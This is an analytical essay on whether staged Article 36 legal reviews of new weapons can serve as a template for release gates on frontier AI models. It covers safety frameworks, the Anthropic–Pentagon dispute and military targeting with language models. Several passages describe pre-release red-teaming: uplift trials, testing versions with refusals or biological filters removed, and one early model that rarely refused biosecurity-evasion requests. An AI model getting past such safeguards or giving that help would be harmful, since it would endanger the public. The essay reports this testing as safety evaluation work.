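# Staged legal review of new weapons as a template for frontier AI release gates

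## Weapons reviews and AI release decisions

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before the weapon reaches its armed forces. This check, called a weapons review or Article 36 review, starts when a state first studies a weapon and continues until the weapon enters service. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a roughly similar decision. They train a system without being able to fully predict what it can do, test it for dangerous abilities, and then decide whether to release it, to whom and with which restrictions. Parts of the weapons procedure might help organise that decision. Which parts would help depends a good deal on the fact that a company reviews a system it will sell, whereas a state reviews a weapon it will use itself.

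### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. The duty applies to "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The drafters left the key terms undefined. Many of the accepted readings come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions and published a guide to the reviews in 2006. Buchan (2026) goes through the article term by term in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

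A weapon is usually understood as any instrument a force can use to attack by injuring people or by destroying or disabling objects. Means of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. McClelland (2003), then a British Army lawyer who reviewed the forces' land equipment, gives the mine-clearance vehicle as an example in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. A method of warfare is the way a force plans to use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or, in Buchan's AI example, attacks by swarms of drones. "New" means new to the state concerned, so a missile that one country's army has used for decades needs a fresh review when another country's army buys it.

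The four occasions for review correspond to stages in a weapon's life. Study is research that a state does itself or pays others to do, and development turns that research into a working design. Acquisition is purchase from a company or another state, and adoption is entry into service. Buchan expects only a light check at the study stage and a closer one once development begins.

The word "employment" limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use. In the ICRC's reading, a reviewer need not work through every possible misuse, because someone could use almost any weapon unlawfully. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows for conditional approval. A poisoned weapon fails review because poison is unlawful in all circumstances, but if a weapon is unlawful only in some settings, the reviewer can approve it with a condition of use, such as a permitted setting or type of target.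 Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should allow against structures and empty vehicles but forbid against people.

Buchan limits the duty to review new weapons to questions of law, including human rights law and environmental law as well as the law of war. A state may choose to examine ethics, military efficiency and cost, but the duty does not require it.

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, so each state chooses who reviews a weapon, on what evidence and in what form. A state that buys a weapon must still reach its own finding, and Buchan stresses that it may not simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review.

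### Where the duty came from

Buchan traces the duty back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European powers renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The Declaration is a distant precedent, because its parties promised to reach a further understanding whenever science improved troops' weapons, which is closer to agreeing to negotiate than to requiring each state to inspect its own arsenal.

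The same worry returned a century later in a more practical form. McClelland explains that states had two ways of restraining weapons, and both left gaps. Rules on how forces may fight left a state free to develop weapons with capabilities the rules had not foreseen, and a treaty against one type of weapon encouraged states to read its definition narrowly. Jevglevskaja adds in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most of what armies own falls under no specific treaty. It falls only under abstract general rules, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, which somebody has to apply to each new design. Sweden and the United States set up systems for this in 1974, while the diplomatic conference that produced the Protocol was still under way. Sweden used a committee, and the United States used individual legal officers.

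Some delegations at that conference wanted an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, and the Protocol of 1977 left the judgement to each state. The design therefore included self-certification from the start, meaning that the organisation that builds or wants to use a system also decides that it is acceptable.

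The United States signed the Protocol but never became a party. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", meaning the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Israel takes a similar position. By Jevglevskaja's count, the Protocol has 174 parties but only about twenty states have a review process, so most parties lack one.

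A second legal basis for weapons reviews, Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, applies to the United States as well. It obliges every party to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it, and the ICRC derives a duty of review from that. Buchan agrees but considers the duty narrower, requiring a check against the law of war alone before a weapon is fielded, with no obligation to begin at the study stage. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) argues that Article 1 suits AI systems whose behaviour may change in service, because its wording is not limited to new weapons or to the time before first use. The two readings are compatible. Article 36 provides stronger support for starting reviews early, while Article 1 is the more natural basis for repeating them later.

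### How a company decides to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest of its time. The same model may write software, explain a virology paper and work alone on a computer for hours, so its developer cannot specify its uses in advance as an engineer can for an artillery shell. The developer trains it on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as intended, testing it at intervals throughout.

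The tests for severe risk measure what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm and how well the safeguards prevent it. Testers measure ability with expert questions, practical tasks in a closed computer environment, and uplift trials, in which people attempt steps of a dangerous project with and without the model's help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that itself tests AI models, describes how Anthropic assessed the biological risk of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran uplift trials with novices, checked whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers often use a version with its refusals switched off to measure a model's full ability. They judge the safeguards by trying to get past them in the protected version.

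A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had argued for risk assessment before deployment and for outside scrutiny, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. A typical framework starts from threat models, which are plausible paths from a model to a catastrophe. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each path, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

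OpenAI's framework has two such levels. The company commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. Of the twelve frameworks METR surveyed, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

Someone must then decide whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages saying that senior leaders at Amazon read the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body has recorded a decision to allow it.

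The developer publishes a system card alongside the model, describing the tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, the company's internal use of the model, how well the model resists users who try to trick it into giving forbidden answers, its false statements, whether it obeys restrictions, and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. The assessment against the safety framework begins only on page 71. The card also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research (a safety laboratory).

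Part of the timeline for OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is public. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio tested versions with full biological safeguards, one without the separate filters that screen for biological danger, and one with no biological safeguards at all. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

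EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for the September release of GPT-6 Astra, explains that a Critical cybersecurity rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Critical is the top rating, but OpenAI's framework still allows a release if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. SecureBio's finding led to a change in the model, but OpenAI still made the decision to release it.

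### The user's review and the seller's

Some elements of the weapons procedure may work only because the reviewer will also be the user, so each element, from its scope to its secrecy, needs to be checked for this. An army that approves a weapon with conditions can write the conditions into its orders and discipline soldiers who ignore them. An AI company can write terms of service, build refusals and filters into the product, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these measures give it less control over its customers than an army has over its soldiers.

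The treatment of misuse is a larger obstacle. Article 36 covers only a weapon's normal or expected use, whereas the AI frameworks concentrate on criminals and terrorists the developer never meant to serve. A reviewer who applied the weapons rule literally could exclude help with a biological weapon as misuse, and would then examine little of what AI companies now test for. A model open to the public is certain to have some malicious users, so their conduct seems to be part of its expected use. But this reading stretches the rule well beyond what a state needs when it reviews a tank for its own army.

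Under weapons law, a developer that tests its own model and finds it fit for sale is in the position of an arms manufacturer, and a state buying a weapon must not rely on the manufacturer's word. Buchan repeats McClelland's warning that outside parties "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Strictly, the counterpart of an Article 36 review would be a check by the customer or by a government. The United States has improvised such checks. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Even so, Sexton points out in *Check Before Launch* that vetting before release is still voluntary.

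Weapons review is a better template for internal use, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without public release. Because the developer is also the user, it knows the tasks, employs the people involved and can enforce its own conditions, much as an army can. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), like the GPT-6 Astra card, already has a section on internal deployment.

A state reviews weapons against treaties and customary rules that it did not write alone, whereas an AI company mostly applies thresholds that it wrote itself. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them set the thresholds.

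### Earlier proposals to borrow from weapons review

Nobody appears to have developed Article 36 into a procedure for releasing civilian AI. AI release is more often compared to drug and aircraft approval, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses to sketch a licensing scheme for models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a suggestion that rules for internal deployment adapt lessons from other dangerous fields, such as biological agents, nuclear reactor research and medical devices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes "release gate regulation", under which companies would first share their safety tests with regulators, who could in time authorise a deployment or demand more tests and safeguards. Its international comparisons are with nuclear control.

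Much of the writing that mentions both AI and Article 36 is about how the existing duty applies to AI that armies use. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law*, for instance, discusses the unsettled question of whether a general-purpose model is itself a weapon or means of warfare. Resolving that question would clarify what a defence ministry has to review, but not how a company should organise its own release decisions.

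*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) borrows explicitly, but only slightly, from weapons review. It describes a hypothetical AI system that defends a state's computer networks, subject to a public "Article 36-style review", a list of forbidden actions, legislative scrutiny of its logs every 30 days and a kill switch. The system passes the paper's own test of human control for most kinds of target but fails for purely civilian ones. Three independent raters all scored the system below the threshold, and the paper identifies the pass as its weakest claim. The system also belongs to a government, and the review is only one of several safeguards, with no explanation of how it would work.

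Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, come closest to applying weapons reviews to AI release decisions. They criticise the US practice of regulating AI by the computing power used in training. They argue that small, specialised systems can be more useful as weapons than large general ones, and cite the Ukrainian military's use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They draw on Article 36 because a weapons review considers effects, foreseeable use and setting as well as physical form. On this basis, they define an AI system as weaponised through either "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either.

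The second half of that definition goes further than Article 36, which does not require reviewers to examine every possible misuse. A system able to design a new pathogen would qualify whatever its developer intended. This extension is probably necessary for AI, but it is Gupta and Reddie's own addition. Their procedure also takes little from weapons review. Anyone who wants to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that these do not materially increase risk, which amounts to a gate. A US government standards body would run continuous tests, and the results would feed into export controls. The proposal does not include successive reviews of a single model from study to adoption.

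## What has to be reviewed

Most of what a defence ministry buys is not a weapon, so someone must decide which purchases need a review. In Belgium, anyone running a programme to study, develop or buy a weapon must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department. That official passes the file to a review commission unless close examination shows that the item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. In the Netherlands, a review begins when a branch of the armed forces asks for one. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes these procedures, based on questionnaires sent to nine governments. Under either system, whether an item is reviewed depends largely on how an official interprets "weapon", "means of warfare" and "method of warfare", which the Protocol does not define.

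### Weapon, means and method

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A missile that only shoots down other missiles is therefore still a weapon. Buchan notes that some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also treat a cyberattack as an attack in this sense if it disables a computer system or deletes its data. For them, a program can be a weapon even if it never damages anything physical.

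National definitions differ in some details. The US Army's definition, as Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded it, covers devices with an "intended effect" of injuring, destroying or disabling. Germany's covers objects "designed or suitable" to do so, which could include a device that nobody built as a weapon. New Zealand includes experimental weapons that are not yet in use. The Netherlands uses no strict definitions and reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight. Germany and the United Kingdom exclude nuclear weapons.

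Means of warfare are harder to define. Germany includes equipment that affects the capacity to defend as well as to attack. Norway's rules go further and require a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, which seems to cover much military software. New Zealand may review means and methods but concedes that it is difficult to say which ones.

A method of warfare has to be a settled way of fighting, so a commander's choice of tactics in a particular battle does not count. Reviews of methods are rare. The Dutch commission had carried out only one by 2017, because the ministry checks most new doctrine through a separate process.

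### Where a weapon ends

A missile depends on sensors and software that don't injure anyone by themselves. In a 2017 paper for a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed that a weapons review include any part that is an "integral element" of the weapon. In their example, a state that buys a targeting sensor and installs it as part of a missile, or as "a critical component of the missile systems as a whole", must consider the sensor when it reviews the missile.

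Buchan interprets the test as making a component part of the weapon if it is critical to enabling an attack. Buchan applies this to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which detects an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to fire and steers the interceptor in flight. Buchan treats all of these functions as a single weapon system because they run without interruption from identifying the target to striking it.

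For a state that reviews means of warfare as well as weapons, the test often changes only the label, since a component that isn't part of the weapon probably counts as a means. The test matters much more in the United States, where policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. The US services also differ on which components count as part of a weapon. According to the definitions Boulanin and Verbruggen collected, the Army counts only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", while the Navy counts components a weapon needs in order to operate. Read strictly, the Navy's definition would cover the missile's targeting sensor, but the Army's would not. The Navy and the Air Force both exclude launch platforms such as aircraft. US military lawyers sometimes advise on a new method of warfare when they review the weapon it involves, but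 no specific rule requires a review of the method itself.

### Lavender, Gospel and navigation software

Buchan uses three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza to ask whether software that only advises people needs a review. Lavender combines data about individuals and marks those it identifies as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. Where's Daddy? tracks the marked people to their homes. Gospel marks buildings and other structures in roughly the same way that Lavender marks people. None of the three systems fires weapons; human analysts check the suggestions, intelligence officers choose the targets, and other staff decide when and how to strike.

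These systems would fail the integral element test as Buchan applies it to Iron Dome, because several human decisions separate the software from the bomb. He argues that they are instead means of warfare, which are usually defined by their direct effect on the capacity to attack. To this definition he adds a rule from earlier work by Boulanin and Verbruggen that a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. All three systems qualify, even though a person makes the final decision, because they help their operators find enemy forces and structures. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship or aircraft navigate does not qualify.

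The weak point is the word "direct". A bomber has to navigate to its target, so navigation software plainly affects the capacity to attack, arguably with fewer human decisions in between than Lavender does. The difference is that Lavender's output helps determine who or what becomes a target. That is a sensible place to draw the line, since the law of war heavily regulates the choice of targets but mostly does not regulate plotting a course. But the line depends on how software is used. If analysts began to select targets with the mapping software, Buchan's reasoning would bring that software under review even though its code had not changed.

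Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, would put less weight on the categories. They favour a functional approach, in which a state asks what a system does, whether international law regulates that function in any way, and whether the system can comply. This would also cover systems that fit the categories poorly, such as an AI-guided vessel built for surveillance.

### How AI rules decide which models to cover

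AI laws also need to separate the systems that matter from the many that do not, but they mostly sort by size. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their safety frameworks must address catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks.

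New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 identified large developers by their spending on computing power. The amended law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and otherwise follows that law closely, including on internal use.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Act is least clear about internal use. Its duties centre on placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But according to the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

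The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. Signatories must evaluate a model at set points during development and may continue only if they judge the risk acceptable (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code therefore covers a model on its way to market while it is still inside the company, but it may not cover a model that its developer never intends to sell.

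Company safety frameworks sort models by what they can do. In OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, whether internal use is covered depends on which danger the tests find and how severe it is. OpenAI's Critical level covers internal use because its safeguards apply during development, while its High level mainly concerns deployment. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

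A compute threshold lets a developer know before training ends whether a model will cross it. A capability threshold is closer to the concern behind the rules, but the developer has to test the model to learn whether the stricter rules apply. Under weapons law, a system's function determines whether it needs review, regardless of its size. Lavender would need a weapons review. Its computing budget is not public, but a system that scores people from surveillance records would hardly need 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 would not cover it. Gupta and Reddie's objection to compute thresholds applies here with some force. Conversely, a frontier model that drafts a ministry's letters would be covered by SB 53 but need no weapons review.

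### When an army uses a frontier model to choose targets

The two regimes overlap when a military adopts a frontier model for targeting, which has already happened. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that US forces used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. The United States says its AI decision-support systems, which included the language models, generated roughly 1,000 targets a day. Its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

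Buchan's reasoning implies that a language model used in this way is a means of warfare. The Wire describes this kind of functional argument as the strongest one for including such models. Under it, a system qualifies if it materially contributes to targeting decisions, however many steps separate it from the strike.

The state that adopts a model must review it. The developer has no equivalent duty because, as Sari and Evans point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, industry is not bound to ensure that its products comply with the law of war. A model's civilian origin does not exempt it from review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano write that a state should review software not originally made for military purposes when it acquires that software for use in conflict. A party to the Protocol that bought a commercial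 model to help select targets would therefore have to review it for that use.

The American position is less certain. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* sets out the current policy, which requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons and requires purchases of both weapons and information systems to comply with domestic and international law. The reviewing lawyer asks whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. These questions fit a new shell better than a program that produces a list of targets, and a lawyer who classed the program as an information system might never ask them.

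The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 was about who may limit such uses. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon considered categorical limits unworkable because military missions are complex, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to confine Claude to what it could "reliably and responsibly do" (Opinio Juris, *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, 2026).

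Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have ruled both ways on the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic. A federal judge blocked the label on 26 March, which Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, describes as an early victory for Anthropic. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting, in a separate challenge under a 2018 procurement law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive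 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear that case.

The Pentagon had a point under weapons law, because Article 36 makes the state responsible for deciding whether a use is lawful, and a supplier's contract terms cannot replace that decision. But "any lawful use" does not identify which uses are lawful. Someone still has to determine that for targeting, intelligence analysis and anything else the forces want to do with the model, and such a contract gives the reviewer no particular use to start from.

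Anthropic's limits covered fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, but not the most pressing use, a model that ranks targets for a human officer to approve. Shoker and Dorsey make this criticism of AI companies' "red lines" in general. They add that the tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support, and that state laws such as Illinois's SB 315 follow the companies' own priorities.

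SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So a frontier model used for targeting can be subject to a safety framework, a system card and a state transparency law, none of which requires anyone to check that use. The remaining check is the military's own testing, but Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so are testing it on the battlefield.

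### Reviewing something without a fixed purpose

A reviewer can identify a howitzer's single intended use from its design documents, but cannot do this for a general-purpose model. Reviewing the model on its own achieves little under the Article 36 standard, because a model that can summarise a maintenance manual has at least one lawful use and so could never be unlawful in all circumstances. The reviewer would approve it, but the approval would provide almost no information about its use in targeting.

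The practical alternative is to review the model together with a stated use. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Germany does something similar with dual-use equipment, which it may review case by case when the intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. A ministry could approve a model for translating intercepted messages and require a separate review before anyone used it to rank targets. The ministry can forbid uses it has not reviewed, but an officer with chat access can find a new use in an afternoon, so the ban will be harder to police than it would be for a howitzer.

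Even a stated use may lack the detail a reviewer needs. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, because the problem was less their design than how the targeting process used them, particularly the speed and volume of targeting they made possible. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. They want states to test the model together with its data and interface, the people operating it, the chain of command and the pace of work. On this view, "target identification with human approval" cannot be reviewed until the reviewer also knows how many targets each analyst will handle and how long the analyst will have for each.

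An AI company deciding on a release knows less about how its product will be used than a state reviewing a weapon does, because customers will choose most of the uses. The threat models in safety frameworks partly make up for this. Each describes a specific use, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen, so that testers have something definite to measure. This is close to reviewing a weapon use by use, except that the company picks the uses because they are dangerous, not because it expects or wants them. Dangers missing from the threat models may go untested, as military targeting mostly has.

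The EU Code of Practice is meant to make such omissions less likely. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, signatories must draw up a broad inventory of risks, run open-ended tests for properties they did not anticipate, and repeat the assessment when there is a substantial change in how a model is built into other systems. Under a rule like that, a move from office work to targeting could trigger a new review, although the Act does not cover systems used only by the military.

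## The stages of review and where a model's gates would fall

The duty under Article 36 applies at study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a state may have to review the same weapon several times. Early on, the reviewer can still change almost anything about the weapon but has little information. Once the weapon is ready for service, the reviewer has test results and a finished product, but the state has already spent most of the money and can change less.

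### From study to adoption

The study stage can begin late, because some research has no military purpose at first. If a government is developing surveillance software for its police and then decides the software would be useful in war, Buchan would require a review from that point. He also applies the duty to review to weapons that a state studies only for export.

Private manufacturers complicate this, because Article 36 does not bind them. On Buchan's reading, a state has no duty to review a weapon that a company designs for the open market until the state examines the product, for example when the company applies for an export licence. He adds that the separate duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires a state to stop companies on its territory from developing or supplying weapons prohibited by that law.

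At the study stage, a reviewer may have only a purpose and a technical idea, such as a laser for disabling cameras. This is enough to check for bans (a treaty forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently) and to list what later tests should measure. Even a light check can be worthwhile, because the state can still drop the idea before spending much on it.

Reviewers look more closely at the development stage, when they have drawings, prototypes and some test results, and engineers can still alter the design. To show how a reviewer can advise commanders on lawful use, Buchan imagines an armed driverless vehicle that reliably tells combatants from civilians when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does far worse at speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. If the reviewer learns of these weaknesses during development, the engineers could also improve the sensors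 or build in a speed limit. A reviewer who first learns of them when the vehicle is about to enter service can do little except restrict its use.

Buchan regards a state that is considering a purchase as already studying the weapon, so a buyer's review starts before the contract. The buyer can examine a finished product and perhaps draw on another army's experience with it, but may combine the weapon with equipment or tactics that the manufacturer never considered. The buyer can reject the weapon, choose another or ask for modifications. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Dutch officials signal a likely refusal early so that the service can withdraw its request or propose an alternative. The Dutch commission's record of rejections therefore understates its influence.

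Buchan thinks the last check, at adoption, can be brief if the weapon passed review during development or purchase. The reviewer now knows how the forces plan to use the weapon and can still influence those plans. Belgium's commission, for example, recommends suitable doctrine and training when it finds that some uses of a weapon would be unlawful. By this stage, changing or refusing the weapon is expensive. Most states then stop reviewing the weapon unless something changes, though Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons while they are in service.

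### When states begin

Article 36 sets no timetable, and the nine governments that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in 2017 had chosen quite different ones. Norway starts very early, usually in the concept or study phase, when its forces identify what they need and settle the technical and financial conditions. It reassesses the legal position if circumstances change significantly. Switzerland starts when planners draft a system's specifications and can review the system again after choosing a particular model or manufacturer. It cannot make the final decision to buy a weapon without a finding that the weapon complies with international law.

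Germany also aims to begin its review as early as possible. It may split the review of a complex weapon into phases that follow the steps of development, and its review group can intervene during procurement. New Zealand starts as soon as it considers a new weapon, including during the trial phase. The United Kingdom has no fixed timetable, and its reviews can last as long as the weapon's development.

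Sweden's reviewers encourage agencies to request a review early, but they do not begin one until asked. Agencies must report all weapons projects to them, so the reviewers should know what is under way. The general US policy on legal reviews lets each military service choose the timing, as long as the service meets the legal requirements before it buys the weapon.

The Swiss arrangement is the closest of these to a release gate. Lawyers take part while the specifications are still on paper, and the purchase cannot go ahead without their finding. Waiting for a request lets the people who want the weapon decide when the review starts, although it could work as well if agencies always asked early. A product team would have the same advantage if it could choose when to notify an AI company's safety reviewers.

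Several states have a faster review route for urgent needs. The Dutch commission offers one if the service that wants the weapon can justify the urgency. New Zealand allows one for operational reasons, and the United Kingdom might use one when its forces need to modify a weapon quickly. In Belgium, legal advisers may assess a weapon alone if the commission cannot meet in time, for instance when troops abroad need to use another state's ammunition. The United States has faster purchasing procedures for equipment that it can field in under two years and below a certain cost, but lawyers must still review the weapon, and that review has no fast track.

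These routes shorten the review or involve fewer people, but someone still has to answer the legal question. The risk is that a hurried answer becomes permanent. The Dutch commission can approve a weapon on condition that it reviews the weapon again after a set period, which would help prevent this.

### The two American approvals

The United States adds another check for autonomous weapons, on top of the ordinary legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer,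 take part both times, but the third official is different at each stage.

Formal development starts fairly late. Outside the largest programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, by which time engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments, so a prototype that troops use in a real operation counts as fielded.

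| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the system, its doctrine and its training let them do so |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
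| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in setting, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the system under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
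| AI ethics principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Officials mostly judge a design and plans at the first approval, and at the second they need evidence that the plans worked. "Appropriate" human judgement has no fixed definition at either stage. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved.

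Many weapons are exempt from both approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The department's purchasing rules must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An AI company could easily copy this by recording why it thought a model did not need a full review.

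The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. A frontier model that could break into computer networks on its own would need neither approval, although this is among the main dangers that AI companies test for. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Software in a weapon system may even find and prioritise targets without either approval, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack.

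The classification depends on intended use as well as ability. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can carry out a whole mission alone, which arguably makes them autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, and on that basis they are semi-autonomous. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval. A model with a dangerous ability that a filter blocks is in a similar position, except that its users, unlike commanders, are not under orders to keep to the approved uses.

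In cases of urgent military need, any of the approving officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approvals. The waiver does not remove the duty to carry out a legal review, which other directives also require.

It is hard to tell whether these gates have ever stopped anything. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). The directive had first been issued about seven years earlier. In January 2023 a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review since. The department may have held reviews in secret, or the exemptions may have covered everything the forces wanted. Either way, the public has no example that shows whether two approvals catch more problems than one.

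### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, so the deadline was 3 September. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Unless it has issued one privately, both approvals still apply as they did in 2023.

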